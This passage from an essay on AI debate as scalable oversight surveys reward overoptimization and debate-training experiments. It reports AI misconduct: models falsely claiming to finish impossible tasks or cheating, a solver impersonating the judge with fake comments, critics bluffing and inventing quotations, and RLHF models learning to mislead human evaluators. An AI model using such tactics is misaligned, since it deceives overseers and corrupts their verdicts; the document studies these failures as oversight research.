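Gao and colleagues tested whether answers really get better as their scores rise. Asking people at every stage would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers to ordinary instructions, then trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimized a language model from the GPT-3 family against one of the smaller models and used the gold model to measure the true quality of its answers.

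The imitation's score kept climbing. The gold score rose at first, then levelled off and fell, a pattern that researchers call overoptimization. If R is the gain in the gold score and d is the square root of the KL divergence, the curves were roughly

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

RL: R = d(α − β ln d).

The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and a larger β makes the decline start sooner. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β. Because KL divergence is the square of d, the whole gain is lost at four times the KL divergence of the peak. On the RL curve, it is lost at e², or about 7.4, times the KL divergence of the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

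Reward models were harder to exploit when they were larger or trained on more data. A larger language model did not exploit the reward model more than a smaller one did, though the study compared only two sizes.

These results are from 2022 and involve models much weaker than today's, but other work has found the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, and it measures quality by GPT-4's verdicts. The RL formula fitted those verdicts well, although a simpler curve did about as well. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, from a course on training with human feedback, describes runs that seem to be going well because the reward keeps climbing, even though performance on other tests peaks and then declines.

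The fall needs an explanation, because random mistakes by the judge would not produce it. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus independent noise, with both following bell curves. Selecting high scores then selects partly for luck, and the share of each gain that is real is

Var(quality) / ( Var(quality) + Var(noise) ).

If quality and noise vary equally, half of every gain in score is a real gain in quality, so true quality grows more slowly than the score but never falls. When quality does fall, Gao and colleagues think the main reason is that optimization produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

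Premise 4, that a judge's error grows with the strength of the search, may therefore be true only beyond a certain point. Moderate pressure could make debates more accurate by improving the honest side's arguments, and heavier pressure could then make them less accurate. If trials apply too little pressure to reach that point, lightly trained debaters might inform a judge better than lawyers would.

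However, the curves are only indirect evidence about people, because they show how well one model imitates another under optimization pressure. Gao and colleagues say their main limitation is that they did not study the gap between what human labellers choose and what they actually want, which is closer to the problem of a judge who picks the wrong side. Their language model also faced no opponent. They thought it was too weak to manipulate the reward model on purpose, so they warned that the curves might not hold for more capable systems.

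### Diminishing returns from more verdicts

Aouad and colleagues connect verdict counts with KL divergence. They study how much optimization can improve answers in the eyes of the real judge when the optimizer has seen only M comparisons and may move only K nats from its starting point. In their mathematical model, the average improvement can't exceed

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } ).

Here σ is the standard deviation of answer quality and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a question. The smaller of the KL budget and the logarithm of the amount of data sets the limit. A developer with few comparisons gains nothing from optimizing very hard and risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

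If p is 1 and the KL limit is ignored, the ceiling is roughly 2.9 standard deviations for a lawyer with 35 verdicts and 4.9 for a training run with 76,800. About 2,200 times as many verdicts raise the ceiling by only two thirds. Since quality here means whatever the judge prefers, the ceiling limits how persuasive an argument can become, whether or not it is true. By this calculation, trained debaters could become more persuasive than lawyers, but by far less than in proportion to the number of verdicts.

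A serious weakness of the comparison is that the mathematical model treats the quality of each answer as independent of the others, so what the optimizer learns about one argument does not help it judge a new one. But lawyers and language models both generalize across arguments, and whichever does so better learns more from each verdict.

In their experiments, Aouad and colleagues increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest true quality that optimization reached at each amount of data. A 70-billion-parameter reward model, rather than people, judged the answers. The highest quality grew roughly in proportion to √(ln M). Growth in proportion to ln M fitted almost as well, while M and √M fitted much worse, so the exact formula is uncertain but the returns clearly diminish. The researchers selected or reweighted ready-made answers instead of running RL.

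### Questions people normally meet and questions debaters choose

A judge's error rate depends on which questions one counts. In a 2025 post for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving distinguish two distributions of questions. The natural distribution is the mix that people ordinarily meet, and the induced distribution is the mix that reaches the human judge once the debaters have learned to play well.

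Judges' error rate in debates can differ from their error rate on ordinary questions because the judge in a long debate rules only on the small dispute that remains at the end, not on the original question. A debater defending a wrong answer does best by steering towards a question that people tend to get wrong. People who answer 99% of ordinary questions correctly could still be wrong about every question that trained debaters bring them, if all those questions came from the remaining 1%. Hilton and Irving conclude that a low error rate on ordinary questions is not enough to make debate safe.

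KL divergence shows how little steering this would take. If people get a share ε of natural questions wrong and a share q of induced questions wrong, and steering changes only the mix of questions, the induced distribution must be at least

q · ln(q/ε) + (1 − q) · ln( (1 − q)/(1 − ε) )

nats away from the natural one. For a judge who gets 1% of natural questions wrong, the minimum distances are:

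| Share of questions the judge gets wrong after steering | Minimum KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14 nats |
| 50% | 1.6 nats |
| 90% | 3.8 nats |
| 100% | 4.6 nats |

Best-of-10 is a shift of 1.40 nats, and one only slightly larger could leave a judge who is normally 99% accurate wrong half the time. These are the smallest possible shifts, and they would be enough only if the debaters knew exactly where the judge's errors lie. Real debaters would have to find the errors, their opponents would try to steer the debate away from them, and much of the change in the debaters' behaviour would be unrelated to steering.

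Developers can observe the induced distribution by reading what trained debaters ask the judge, but they still need to measure how often the judge answers correctly. One reader of the post asked how anyone could do this when many of the questions have no answer key. The reply was that for some questions, a team of experts with more time could give a more reliable answer for comparison. Hilton and Irving also propose a protocol in which one debater may overrule a small share of the human answers, but developers would still have to decide which distribution that share refers to.

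Trials fall somewhere between the two distributions. Lawyers choose which points to contest and how to frame them, but the charges, the available witnesses and the trial judge's rulings limit those choices. Even if juries were right in 95% of trials, that figure would apply to questions lawyers had shaped within those limits, so it would not cap the error rate for questions that trained debaters had selected.

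### When one argument in a hundred fools the judge

The same reasoning applies to individual arguments. Suppose 1% of the arguments a debater might make for a wrong answer would fool the judge. If the debater draws n of them independently, the probability that at least one would work is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If a judge resists 99% of bad arguments and errs independently on each, the chance that at least one of n bad arguments would fool the judge is about 10% for n = 10, 63% for n = 100 and 95% for n = 300. The judge is therefore quite safe from a debater who offers one bad argument at random, but not from one who can search through a few hundred.

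To keep the risk of being fooled at 10% against a search through 1,000 bad arguments, the judge could fall for no more than about one bad argument in 9,500. Showing with 95% confidence that a judge is this reliable would require testing the judge on about 28,500 randomly chosen bad arguments without a failure. Even Kalven and Zeisel's survey of 3,576 trials would be too small for that.

The formula assumes that each argument has an independent chance of fooling the judge. But the judge's errors may depend on the question rather than the argument. If a judge would believe anything on one question in a hundred and nothing false on the others, the error rate would stay at 1% however many arguments the debater tried. Arguments from the same model also tend to resemble one another, so a hundred drafts may contain far fewer than a hundred different ideas.

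The debater must also be able to tell which argument works. Best-of-n uses the judge's own scores for this, while a lawyer mostly has to guess. If the debater recognizes only half of the arguments that would work and never mistakes a useless one for a good one, its chance of finding one that works among 100 falls from 63% to 39%. If it chooses blindly, the chance is 1%, the same as if it had considered only one argument.

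Finally, the calculation assumes that nobody answers the argument. Suppose an opponent can rebut nine in ten of the arguments that would otherwise fool the judge. A debater that searches through 100 arguments but can't predict which ones will be rebutted then succeeds about 6% of the time. If it can predict this, it can search for arguments the opponent will fail to rebut, and its chance rises to about 10%. It may learn to do so under RL, because the judge decides after the rebuttal and training rewards the arguments that survive.

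### Errors that reviewers miss

Optimization can also lower the share of errors that a judge catches without creating new errors. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl, Irving and colleagues (2026) make this point about plans to have AI agents do safety research. They argue that training on human feedback optimizes research to look correct to its reviewers, so the remaining errors are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

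Suppose a batch of AI-written research contains 100 errors, of which human reviewers would notice 90. Training penalizes the errors they notice and removes nine tenths of them, leaving nine, along with the 10 that reviewers miss. The work is much better, with 19 errors instead of 100, but reviewers now catch 47% of the errors instead of 90%, although their ability has not changed. If they judge the work by how few errors they find, they will also be too confident in it, because they find only nine of the 19.

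So far, training has not added any hidden errors. Training would add them if they helped the work win approval, for example by making a weak result look stronger. If their number doubled to 20, more mistakes would get past the reviewers than before training. Premise 4 depends on this second effect, because a judge's verdicts become less accurate only if more errors get through. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that continued optimization could make errors increasingly hard to spot, but they do not measure this.

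Bowkis and colleagues cite evidence that current models produce work that looks better than it is. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 impossible coding tasks, and in 29% of samples the model falsely claimed to have finished. In a similar test by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, but they expect this to change as agents take on work that is harder to check.

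Some errors may be hard to notice because people don't make them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for deceptive behaviour and names the file "scheming_test.py", so the model being tested can tell what the test is for. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to look for it. Jurors and trial judges can draw on a lifetime of experience with people who exaggerate or leave things out, so their record in court is little evidence of how they would handle mistakes that no human advocate makes.

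Debate is meant to break a problem into smaller questions for people to judge, but Bowkis and colleagues expect human experts to still disagree on some of them. Breaking up the problem would still be worthwhile if people could judge each part more reliably than the whole. Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how far this is true of safety research.

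## Experiments that increase the pressure on an AI judge

Gao and colleagues' language model faced no opponent, so their curves can't show whether a debate would hold up better under pressure. Since 2024, several research groups have optimized debaters to different degrees on questions with known answers and measured how accuracy changed. Most used AI judges because the experiments need thousands of verdicts.

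These studies report two kinds of accuracy. Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right. Answer accuracy is the share of debaters' proposed solutions that are right. It matters to a developer who plans to use the trained model without a debate. Premise 4 concerns only the judge's errors, and in some experiments the two measures moved in opposite directions.

### Early results with hidden texts

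In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted. To make a debater more persuasive without training it, the researchers had an AI judge choose among several of its possible arguments, a method called best-of-n selection. Judges were generally more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. With debates, AI judges answered 76% of the questions correctly and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% for judges who had neither the story nor a debate.

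The result for human judges is encouraging, but much of the gain may come from the quotations. Someone who hasn't read a story learns something from almost any genuine passage, whoever chose it. Jurors are usually in a different position because they hear all the admitted evidence and may still not know whom to believe.

Arnesen and colleagues also caution that it was unclear whether more skill still brought more accuracy among the strongest debaters, which were at about the level of GPT-4. They add that the AI judge agreed with the most persuasive consultants over 90% of the time, which may have made consultancy, the condition without an opponent, look worse than it had to. In 2024, a team led by Zachary Kenton saw a similar benefit from debate on reading questions but could not reproduce it on other kinds of task.

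Arnesen and colleagues then tested whether the pattern would hold when the debaters were trained. An earlier attempt at Anthropic, which Ansh Radhakrishnan described in a 2023 progress update, had not clearly improved judge accuracy. Arnesen and colleagues also used QuALITY stories, and their fully trained debater beat the version from before self-play in 82.5% of debates. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, or about 17 more right answers on the 433 test questions. Training also made consultants more persuasive, raising their win rate from 36% to about half, but the judge became no more accurate.

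Debate training and consultancy training had different effects on quoting. The trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than they had at the start. The trained consultants quoted about 70% less, though this figure is uncertain, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speeches repeated quotes from their first. A consultant has little reason to bring more evidence if the judge never sees evidence for the other side.

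However, the opponent did not help in the way debate's inventors had in mind. Arnesen and colleagues compared the debates with several ways of presenting the consultants' speeches:

| What the judge read | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant arguing for one answer | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, in separate readings, with the scores averaged | 72% |
| Both consultants' speeches side by side | 75% |
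| A debate | 77% |

Most of the improvement came from showing the judge the case for both answers. Letting the debaters reply to each other added at most 2 points, and the judge did just as well with one-turn debates, in which nobody could reply. In this experiment the judge seems mainly to have compared the two sides' quotations, whereas Irving and colleagues expected debate to work because an opponent would expose each lie.

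The pressure was also mild, since the debater was a small model with 8 billion parameters that went through only two rounds of training. If error rises only past a certain level of pressure, this experiment may have stopped well short of it.

### Training until the judge fails

Kenton and colleagues (2026) kept training until a judge without help from a critic clearly began to fail. The math problems were similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, and the judge could read the solver's full submission. A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class was both solver and critic, and the frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge got 66.7% of the held-out problems right when it tried to solve them itself. The solver began slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the run a weaker model was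 judging a stronger one.

The researchers compared a solver that faced the judge alone with one that also faced a critic. For reference, they trained a third solver on rewards from the answer key.

| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, with no opponent | 72.6% |
| The judge, after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| The answer key | 77.3% |

Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key, but this was a gain of only 2 points. The answer-key figure comes from a single run, while the other two figures pool three and four runs. The statistics also treat several attempts at one problem as independent, which Kenton and colleagues acknowledge makes the results look more certain than they are.

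The difference was larger after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, whereas with a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak for the rest of the run. A developer with an answer key could stop training at the peak, but debate is meant for questions without one, where nobody would know when accuracy had started to fall.

To follow the judge's reliability, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely yes-or-no verdicts track the truth. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. It can expose a failure that a simple count of right verdicts would understate. Suppose a solver gets 75 of 100 problems right both early and late in training, and learns in between only how to please the judge:

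| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions the judge accepts | 70 of 75 | 74 of 75 |
| Wrong solutions the judge accepts | 5 of 25 | 20 of 25 |
| Solver's average reward | 75% | 94% |
| Verdicts that are right | 90% | 79% |
| Matthews correlation | 0.73 | 0.34 |

Late in training, the judge still gets 79% of its verdicts right, but mostly because it accepts almost every solution and most of them are correct. In the real runs, the correlation fell steadily when the solver faced the judge alone and stayed stable for much longer when a critic also took part.

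The unopposed solver learned to win over the judge by inserting fake comments from the judge or the critic into its solutions. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. It also wrote in an authoritative tone, skipped steps and declared problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Against a critic, the solver still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but it did not make a habit of impersonating the judge or the critic.

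Training on only a fifth of the problems sped up this process. The solver's reward on the training problems rose faster, while its accuracy on new ones suffered. Its ability to persuade the judge also carried over to new problems better than its mathematical skill did. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's exploitable errors may be much the same on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. This supports the earlier point that training favours general tactics.

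The critic seems to have helped only when it was trained together with the solver. In preliminary runs with a critic that did not learn, the solver did no better than with no critic. Two other attempts to help the judge also failed. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led the solver to exploit it faster. Having the solver write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and did not prevent the later decline.

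### When the judge is weaker still

Kenton and colleagues repeated the experiment with a weakened judge, which could not reason step by step before deciding and had to answer in fewer than fifty words. This judge probably could not solve the problems itself, so it had to rely on the debaters. The unopposed solver exploited it faster than it had exploited the normal judge. Adding a critic slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting the solver reply to the critic slowed it further. With both a critique and a reply, the solver was almost as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and a critique alone.

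In the debates, the critic bluffed, invented quotations from the solution, falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and put its claims in bold type and capitals. The solver replied with capitals and accusations too. Yet the judge focused more on the mathematics when it saw the solver's reply than when the critic had the last word. An opponent may therefore help a judge even when both sides behave badly, as long as each has a reason to attack the other's bluffs.

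Some judges may be too weak for debate to help them. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that on coding, logic and mathematics, debate improved on consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. Irving and Askell suspected a similar threshold for people. However, the debaters in these tests had not been trained to win, so a judge above the threshold could still fall below it as optimization pressure rises. Kenton and colleagues, describing the same team's research, report that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

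Even a critic that can recognize the truth may have trouble persuading a judge of it. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for bringing the judge to the right verdict, whether that meant defending the solution or attacking it, but the critic improved only slowly. When they instead rewarded a critic for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to do so reasonably well. The first critic may have improved slowly because the judge was too hard to sway or its verdicts were too noisy to learn from. Irving and colleagues' central claim, that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, has little bearing on a judge who doesn't respond to a sound refutation.

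### The critic that won by writing more

The stable results depended on a word limit. Kenton and colleagues added it after their early runs, in which longer and longer critiques won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right.

A critic that always wins harms the solver's training as well as the judge's verdicts. Apart from penalties, the solver's and critic's rewards add up to 1, so the solver gets nearly zero for good and bad solutions alike. RL then has almost no differences in reward to learn from.

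The researchers stated the word limit in the critic's instructions and penalized the critic more the further it went over. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all kept the game balanced, with similar peak accuracy. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive, using bold type and emphatic language. It occasionally dominated the game, but the solver's accuracy remained stable. However, 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error that the judge would have understood from a longer explanation.

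Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models and methods, debate training will probably lead debaters to exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them. This matters for the argument about courts because an equally skilled opponent does not make the contest equal when a judge's bias favours one role. The two debaters were copies of the same model and trained together, so they were about as evenly matched as debaters can be, but the critic's job gave it more opportunity to use length against the judge.

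### Better answers from worse verdicts

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a solver and critic on mathematics. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model played both roles, and the weaker of the two judges was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In one version of the game, the solver proposed a solution, the critic attacked it, the solver replied, and the critic responded last.

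The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, repeating that it was incomplete or not a real proof. In the longer game, it also learned to feign agreement at first ("the proposal appears correct") and then attack the solution in its final speech, when the solver could no longer answer. The weak judge's verdicts became much worse after about 50 training steps, mostly because it rejected correct solutions. A stronger judge's verdicts also became worse, but more slowly.

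The solver's accuracy nevertheless kept rising throughout, and with the weak judge it ended up higher than without a critic. A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose 80 of 100 solutions are right, and the critic's attacks lead the judge to accept only 10% of the right ones and 2% of the wrong ones. Only about 28 of the judge's 100 verdicts are then correct, whereas accepting every solution would give 80. But a right solution is still five times as likely as a wrong one to earn a reward, and the solver can learn from that difference.

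A court needs the verdict to be right because someone goes to prison or pays damages because of it. But a developer who only wants a better solver can tolerate many wrong verdicts if right solutions still score higher on average. Premise 4 held in this experiment, since the judge's error grew with training, but the expected harm did not occur. It would occur if people used the verdicts directly, for example to decide whether to trust a piece of AI research.

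The evidence is preliminary. The main results come from one run of each version, and Kenton and colleagues note that the starting model could already solve most of the problems. They think this is why the other team limited how long the model could reason before answering, which made the task artificially harder. The model may have needed little guidance from the judge to improve.

### Choosing among ready-made debates

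A training run changes both sides at once, so it is hard to tell whether a result comes from the solver's training or the critic's. A post from the research group Arcadia Alignment (2026) describes using best-of-n selection to separate the two effects. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. In some debates it also wrote 20 replies to each critique. A weaker AI judge then estimated, for every exchange, the probability that the solution was right. From these scores the researchers could calculate which solution a best-of-n solver would choose against a critic that selected critiques at random, or against one that picked the most damaging of ten.

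The main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6, with extended reasoning switched off to save money, and the main judge was the open-weight Qwen3.6-35B. Writing a full set of debates cost about $500 per question, so the main experiment covered only 28 questions from LiveCodeBench (programming), ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) and miniF2F (formal proofs in the language Lean).

Without a critic, more selection lowered accuracy in some areas and raised it in others. On the programming questions, choosing solutions by the judge's score raised the solver's win rate but lowered its accuracy, and something similar happened on the proofs. On the puzzles, accuracy rose by about 20 points. The judge's scores apparently tracked right answers well enough on the puzzles but could be badly misleading about code. The error curve in the argument about courts may therefore rise for one kind of question and fall for another,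 even with the same judge.

The damage also appeared early. Selecting the best of 20 solutions moves a model only about 2 nats from its starting point, by the best-of-n formula given earlier. A lawyer could write 20 versions of an opening speech, but could not score them by performing each one before the actual jury and seeing how it would vote.

Adding a critic reversed most of the damage on programming and proofs. A further reply from the solver helped on programming and puzzles but lowered accuracy on proofs. Longer transcripts might help simply because the model does more work, so the researchers also let an unopposed solver reason at the same length as the longest debates. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but the extra reasoning did better on proofs.

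Choosing the most damaging critique instead of a random one made almost no difference on average. Arcadia Alignment considers this result inconclusive because its method was too noisy to detect small effects. If the finding holds, it weakens the case for self-play, in which the critic is supposed to improve along with the solver. It also appears to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, in which a critic that did not learn did not help.

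The two results may be compatible. A best-of-n solver chooses among solutions that it would have written anyway, and few of these are likely to exploit a particular critic's weaknesses. An RL solver can adapt to a fixed critic over a whole training run until the critic no longer catches its mistakes. Arcadia Alignment suggests that optimizing the critic may help only once the solver has begun to exploit debates with an ordinary critic. Best-of-n also treats each question separately, so it can't reveal a trick that a model learns on one question and uses on all the others, like the one Kenton and colleagues' impersonating solver learned.

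### Turning the pressure up and down on images

A 2026 experiment reused the image game from "AI safety via debate" and varied the debaters' strength in small steps. The judge, a small image classifier, saw only four of the 36 squares in each picture. In consultancy, one agent named what the picture showed and chose all four squares to support its claim. In debate, an opponent chose two of the four squares and tried to make the judge doubt the claim.

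The researchers controlled the pressure with a quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the top-scoring share of its options instead of always taking the best. When the share is 100%, the agent chooses squares at random. As the share shrinks, its choices get closer to the best option for it. The agents searched the possible choices directly instead of learning how to choose, so the results show how exact optimization affects this judge, without the chance effects of a training run.

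The experiment used six sets of images, which the judge had learned to recognize from randomly chosen squares. On all six, the lone agent's claims became less accurate as it became stronger, with accuracy falling by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points from the weakest setting to the strongest. With an opponent of equal strength, accuracy stayed nearly flat, with changes ranging from a 4.0-point drop to a 1.8-point gain. At full strength, debate was 4.8 to 22.9 points more accurate than consultancy.

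This study gives the most direct support of any for the idea that error depends on the balance between the two sides and hardly at all on how strong they both are. Shifting the balance by strengthening the opponent generally made the first agent's claims a little more honest, but it left the judge with less useful evidence, so the judge's guesses about the picture got worse.

Still, debate hardly improved on blind selection, in which the agent uses no strategy and names whatever class the judge favours on average over all possible sets of squares. Even the best debates were at most 2.9 points more accurate. The opponent mainly kept the first agent away from rare, misleading combinations of squares and did little to bring out better evidence. That works for pictures because random squares usually point to the right answer, but random lines from a long contract would be of little help in a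 dispute about one clause.

The researchers then trained the judges on the squares that the agents actually chose, updating them as the agents adapted. Consultancy recovered, and on MNIST digits the agent's claims were right 94.4% of the time when the judge could see them. No version of debate was meaningfully better, because training the judge had removed most of the weakness that the opponent guarded against. The frozen judge in most debate experiments is thus a pessimistic choice, at least when developers have known answers to train it on. They usually won't have them for the questions debate is meant to address.

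### When the pressure never builds

A training run can also fail without telling anyone much about the judge. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small models on prover-estimator debate, a newer protocol designed to stop a dishonest debater from hiding an error in a mass of difficult steps. It works as follows:

1. A prover breaks a claim into smaller claims.
2. An estimator gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
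3. The prover picks the one on which it thinks the estimator is most mistaken, and breaks that down in turn.
4. When a claim is simple enough, a trusted judge decides whether it is true, and this determines the rewards.

In theory, a dishonest prover gains nothing when the estimator is well calibrated. Guan and Hou used Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on QuALITY questions, with stronger commercial models as the trusted judge. Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The estimator's accuracy was about 60%, and in a sample debate its estimates stayed near 50% even though it could read the whole story. The prover's smaller claims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

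Guan and Hou conclude that the agents fell into strategies that exploit the estimator's weaknesses or into exchanges that convey no information. Their measurements support only the second claim. The prover's KL divergence from its starting model stayed almost flat and its average reward was mostly negative, so training had barely changed it, and it can't have searched hard for the judge's errors. The experiment is evidence that incentives that are good in theory may be hard to turn into training that works, but it provides little evidence about premise 4. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between incentives and learning and deny that it is merely a matter of scale, but they list small models, shallow debates and noisy judging among their limitations.

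Prover-estimator debate prescribes what each side may do at each step. In most other studies, debaters argue freely. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines this looser format.

### What carries over to human judges

Kenton et al., Wells et al. and Arcadia Alignment used only AI judges, and some of the exploits they found probably wouldn't work on people. Few people would accept a solution because it contained a line claiming that the judge was already convinced. Someone who read several such solutions would become suspicious, but a frozen AI judge evaluates each one with no memory of the others.

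Other tactics, such as a confident tone, a long list of objections or a late change of position, are closer to what lawyers and salespeople do and could sway a person too. Liu and colleagues' 8.6-point effect shows that rhetoric can change human verdicts. An invented quotation might fool a hurried person but not one who looked it up. Experiments on AI judges can suggest tactics to test on people, but they don't establish how large the effect on people would be.

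The findings that follow from the rewards seem most likely to apply to human judges. A critic that gains only from rejection will learn to argue for rejection, whoever is judging, and will benefit from having the last word if the judge is at all impressionable. An unopposed solver will drift towards whatever the judge accepts. How soon this makes verdicts less accurate depends on the judge, and it varied widely even among AI models. The accuracy of Wells and colleagues' weaker judge began to fall sharply after about 50 steps, while that of Kenton and colleagues' normal judge held steady for most of a run with a critic's help.

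The gap between debater and judge may also differ in kind when the judge is human. Kenton and colleagues used a judge and debaters with similar designs and training, and they warn that people overseeing a much more capable system might fail in quite different ways. They add that developers might in practice use an older model to judge a newer one, in which case the experiment would be a fair imitation.

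People may also benefit more from a debate than AI judges do, as they did in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, although no one had optimized those debates against the judges. Judges who began unsure benefited most, and verdicts that judges felt confident about after the debate were more often right. Arnesen and colleagues, however, rewarded their debaters for raising the judge's confidence. Under that kind of training, confidence could stop indicating accuracy, so a developer might not be able to rely only on confident verdicts.

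Most of the tasks in these experiments also have checkable answers, which probably makes them easier to judge than the questions debate is meant for. A critic can point to the step where a flawed proof fails. Flawed arguments about value or policy may have no such step, and Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder there to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one.

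## Evidence from people who judged optimized or manipulative arguments

*AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) calls the human judgments behind AI training "strikingly under-examined". The existing experiments on people range from debates in which researchers scripted a trick for one side to training runs that rewarded a model for pleasing people. Some participants had to find the right answer, as a debate judge does, while others only reported whether they had changed their minds.

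### Scripted tactics in detective debates

Liu and colleagues applied fairly mild pressure, because they chose their tactics in advance and had a language model write them into the debates. They built the debates from four detective stories with known solutions. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers had thought guilty. Each side described the scene, made its case and then rebutted the other's. Neither side could invent facts.

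For the manipulated debates, the researchers had the model rewrite one side's argument and rebuttal using one of four tactics. Anchoring exploited judges' tendency to rely on information they had seen early on. Verbosity made the speeches longer, the fallacy tactic used flawed reasoning such as a false choice between two options, and jargon added technical or legal-sounding language with no extra substance. In some debates the side accusing the culprit used the tactic, and in others the opposing side did. There were 64 manipulated debates and four plain ones. Each of the 369 participants read one debate and could earn a 50-cent bonus for naming the culprit.

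| Tactic | Shift towards the side using it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All four together | 8.6 points | 2.9 to 14.2 |
| Verbosity | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |

Only the combined effect is distinguishable from chance. The study was too small to determine whether each tactic worked on its own. It planned for only 80 people to see each one, and reliably detecting an 8.6-point edge takes about 265 verdicts even in the simplest case. The verbosity result is also hard to interpret because the longer speeches contained an additional supporting reason, and a judge who responds to another reason is not necessarily biased.

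Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the true culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This gap may not reflect an advantage to speaking first, because that side always spoke first in two of the stories and always spoke second in the other two. The second pair of stories may have been harder to judge.

If the two groups were about the same size, as the researchers planned, judges were right about 52% of the time overall, barely better than guessing. The debates seem to have been as evenly balanced as the cases in mock-jury research, so the tactics would probably change fewer verdicts where the evidence clearly favoured one side.

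Liu and colleagues also screened the manipulated debates, much as a jury consultant pretests an argument. Six AI models judged each debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model switched to the side using the tactic and none switched away. Otherwise, they generated a new version. This amounts to a small search for arguments that persuade stand-in judges. No human judged the rejected versions, so it is unclear how much the screening added to the effect on people.

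The researchers added the tactic to one side's speeches but left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent's rebuttals answered speeches that didn't contain it. A live opponent could have pointed out a fallacy or translated the jargon, which might have reduced the effect. On the other hand, training could have refined the tactics over thousands of verdicts.

Even an 8.6-point advantage would matter in training. By the formula for ideal training given earlier, a tactic that adds 8.6 points to the win rate and starts in 1% of speeches would end up in about 43% of them at β = 0.02, but only about 3% at β = 0.07, roughly the setting Arnesen and colleagues used. Liu and colleagues did not test whether such tactics emerge in training.

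Noticing the tactic may offer some protection. After the verdict, the researchers asked the judges whether either side had seemed biased. The 88 judges who correctly identified the side using the tactic had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. But people who had already rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased. Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on things like motive or opportunity. This too is only a correlation, and some stories may have offered more useful physical evidence than others.

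### Answers trained to win approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) applied much more optimization pressure in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They measured how well people judged a model's work before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually takes its rewards from a reward model. The model had no opponent, so the setup was closer to consultancy than to debate.

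In two of the training runs, a small language model answered two-choice questions about QuALITY stories and argued for its answers. The reward model in one run was trained on verdicts on arguments from Khan and colleagues' debate research, and the reward model in the other was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. In a third run, a model wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. The researchers chose this reward because people in a pilot study had checked programs similarly, by writing two or three simple tests.

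Then 35 freelancers judged the answers about stories, with the text in front of them and three minutes for each answer. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests.

| | Stories, reward based on debate research | Stories, reward based on Chatbot Arena | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong answers that people accepted | 41% before, 65% after | 47% before, 70% after | 30% before, 48% after |
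| Human verdicts that were wrong | 43% before, 59% after | 41% before, 48% after | 31% before, 46% after |

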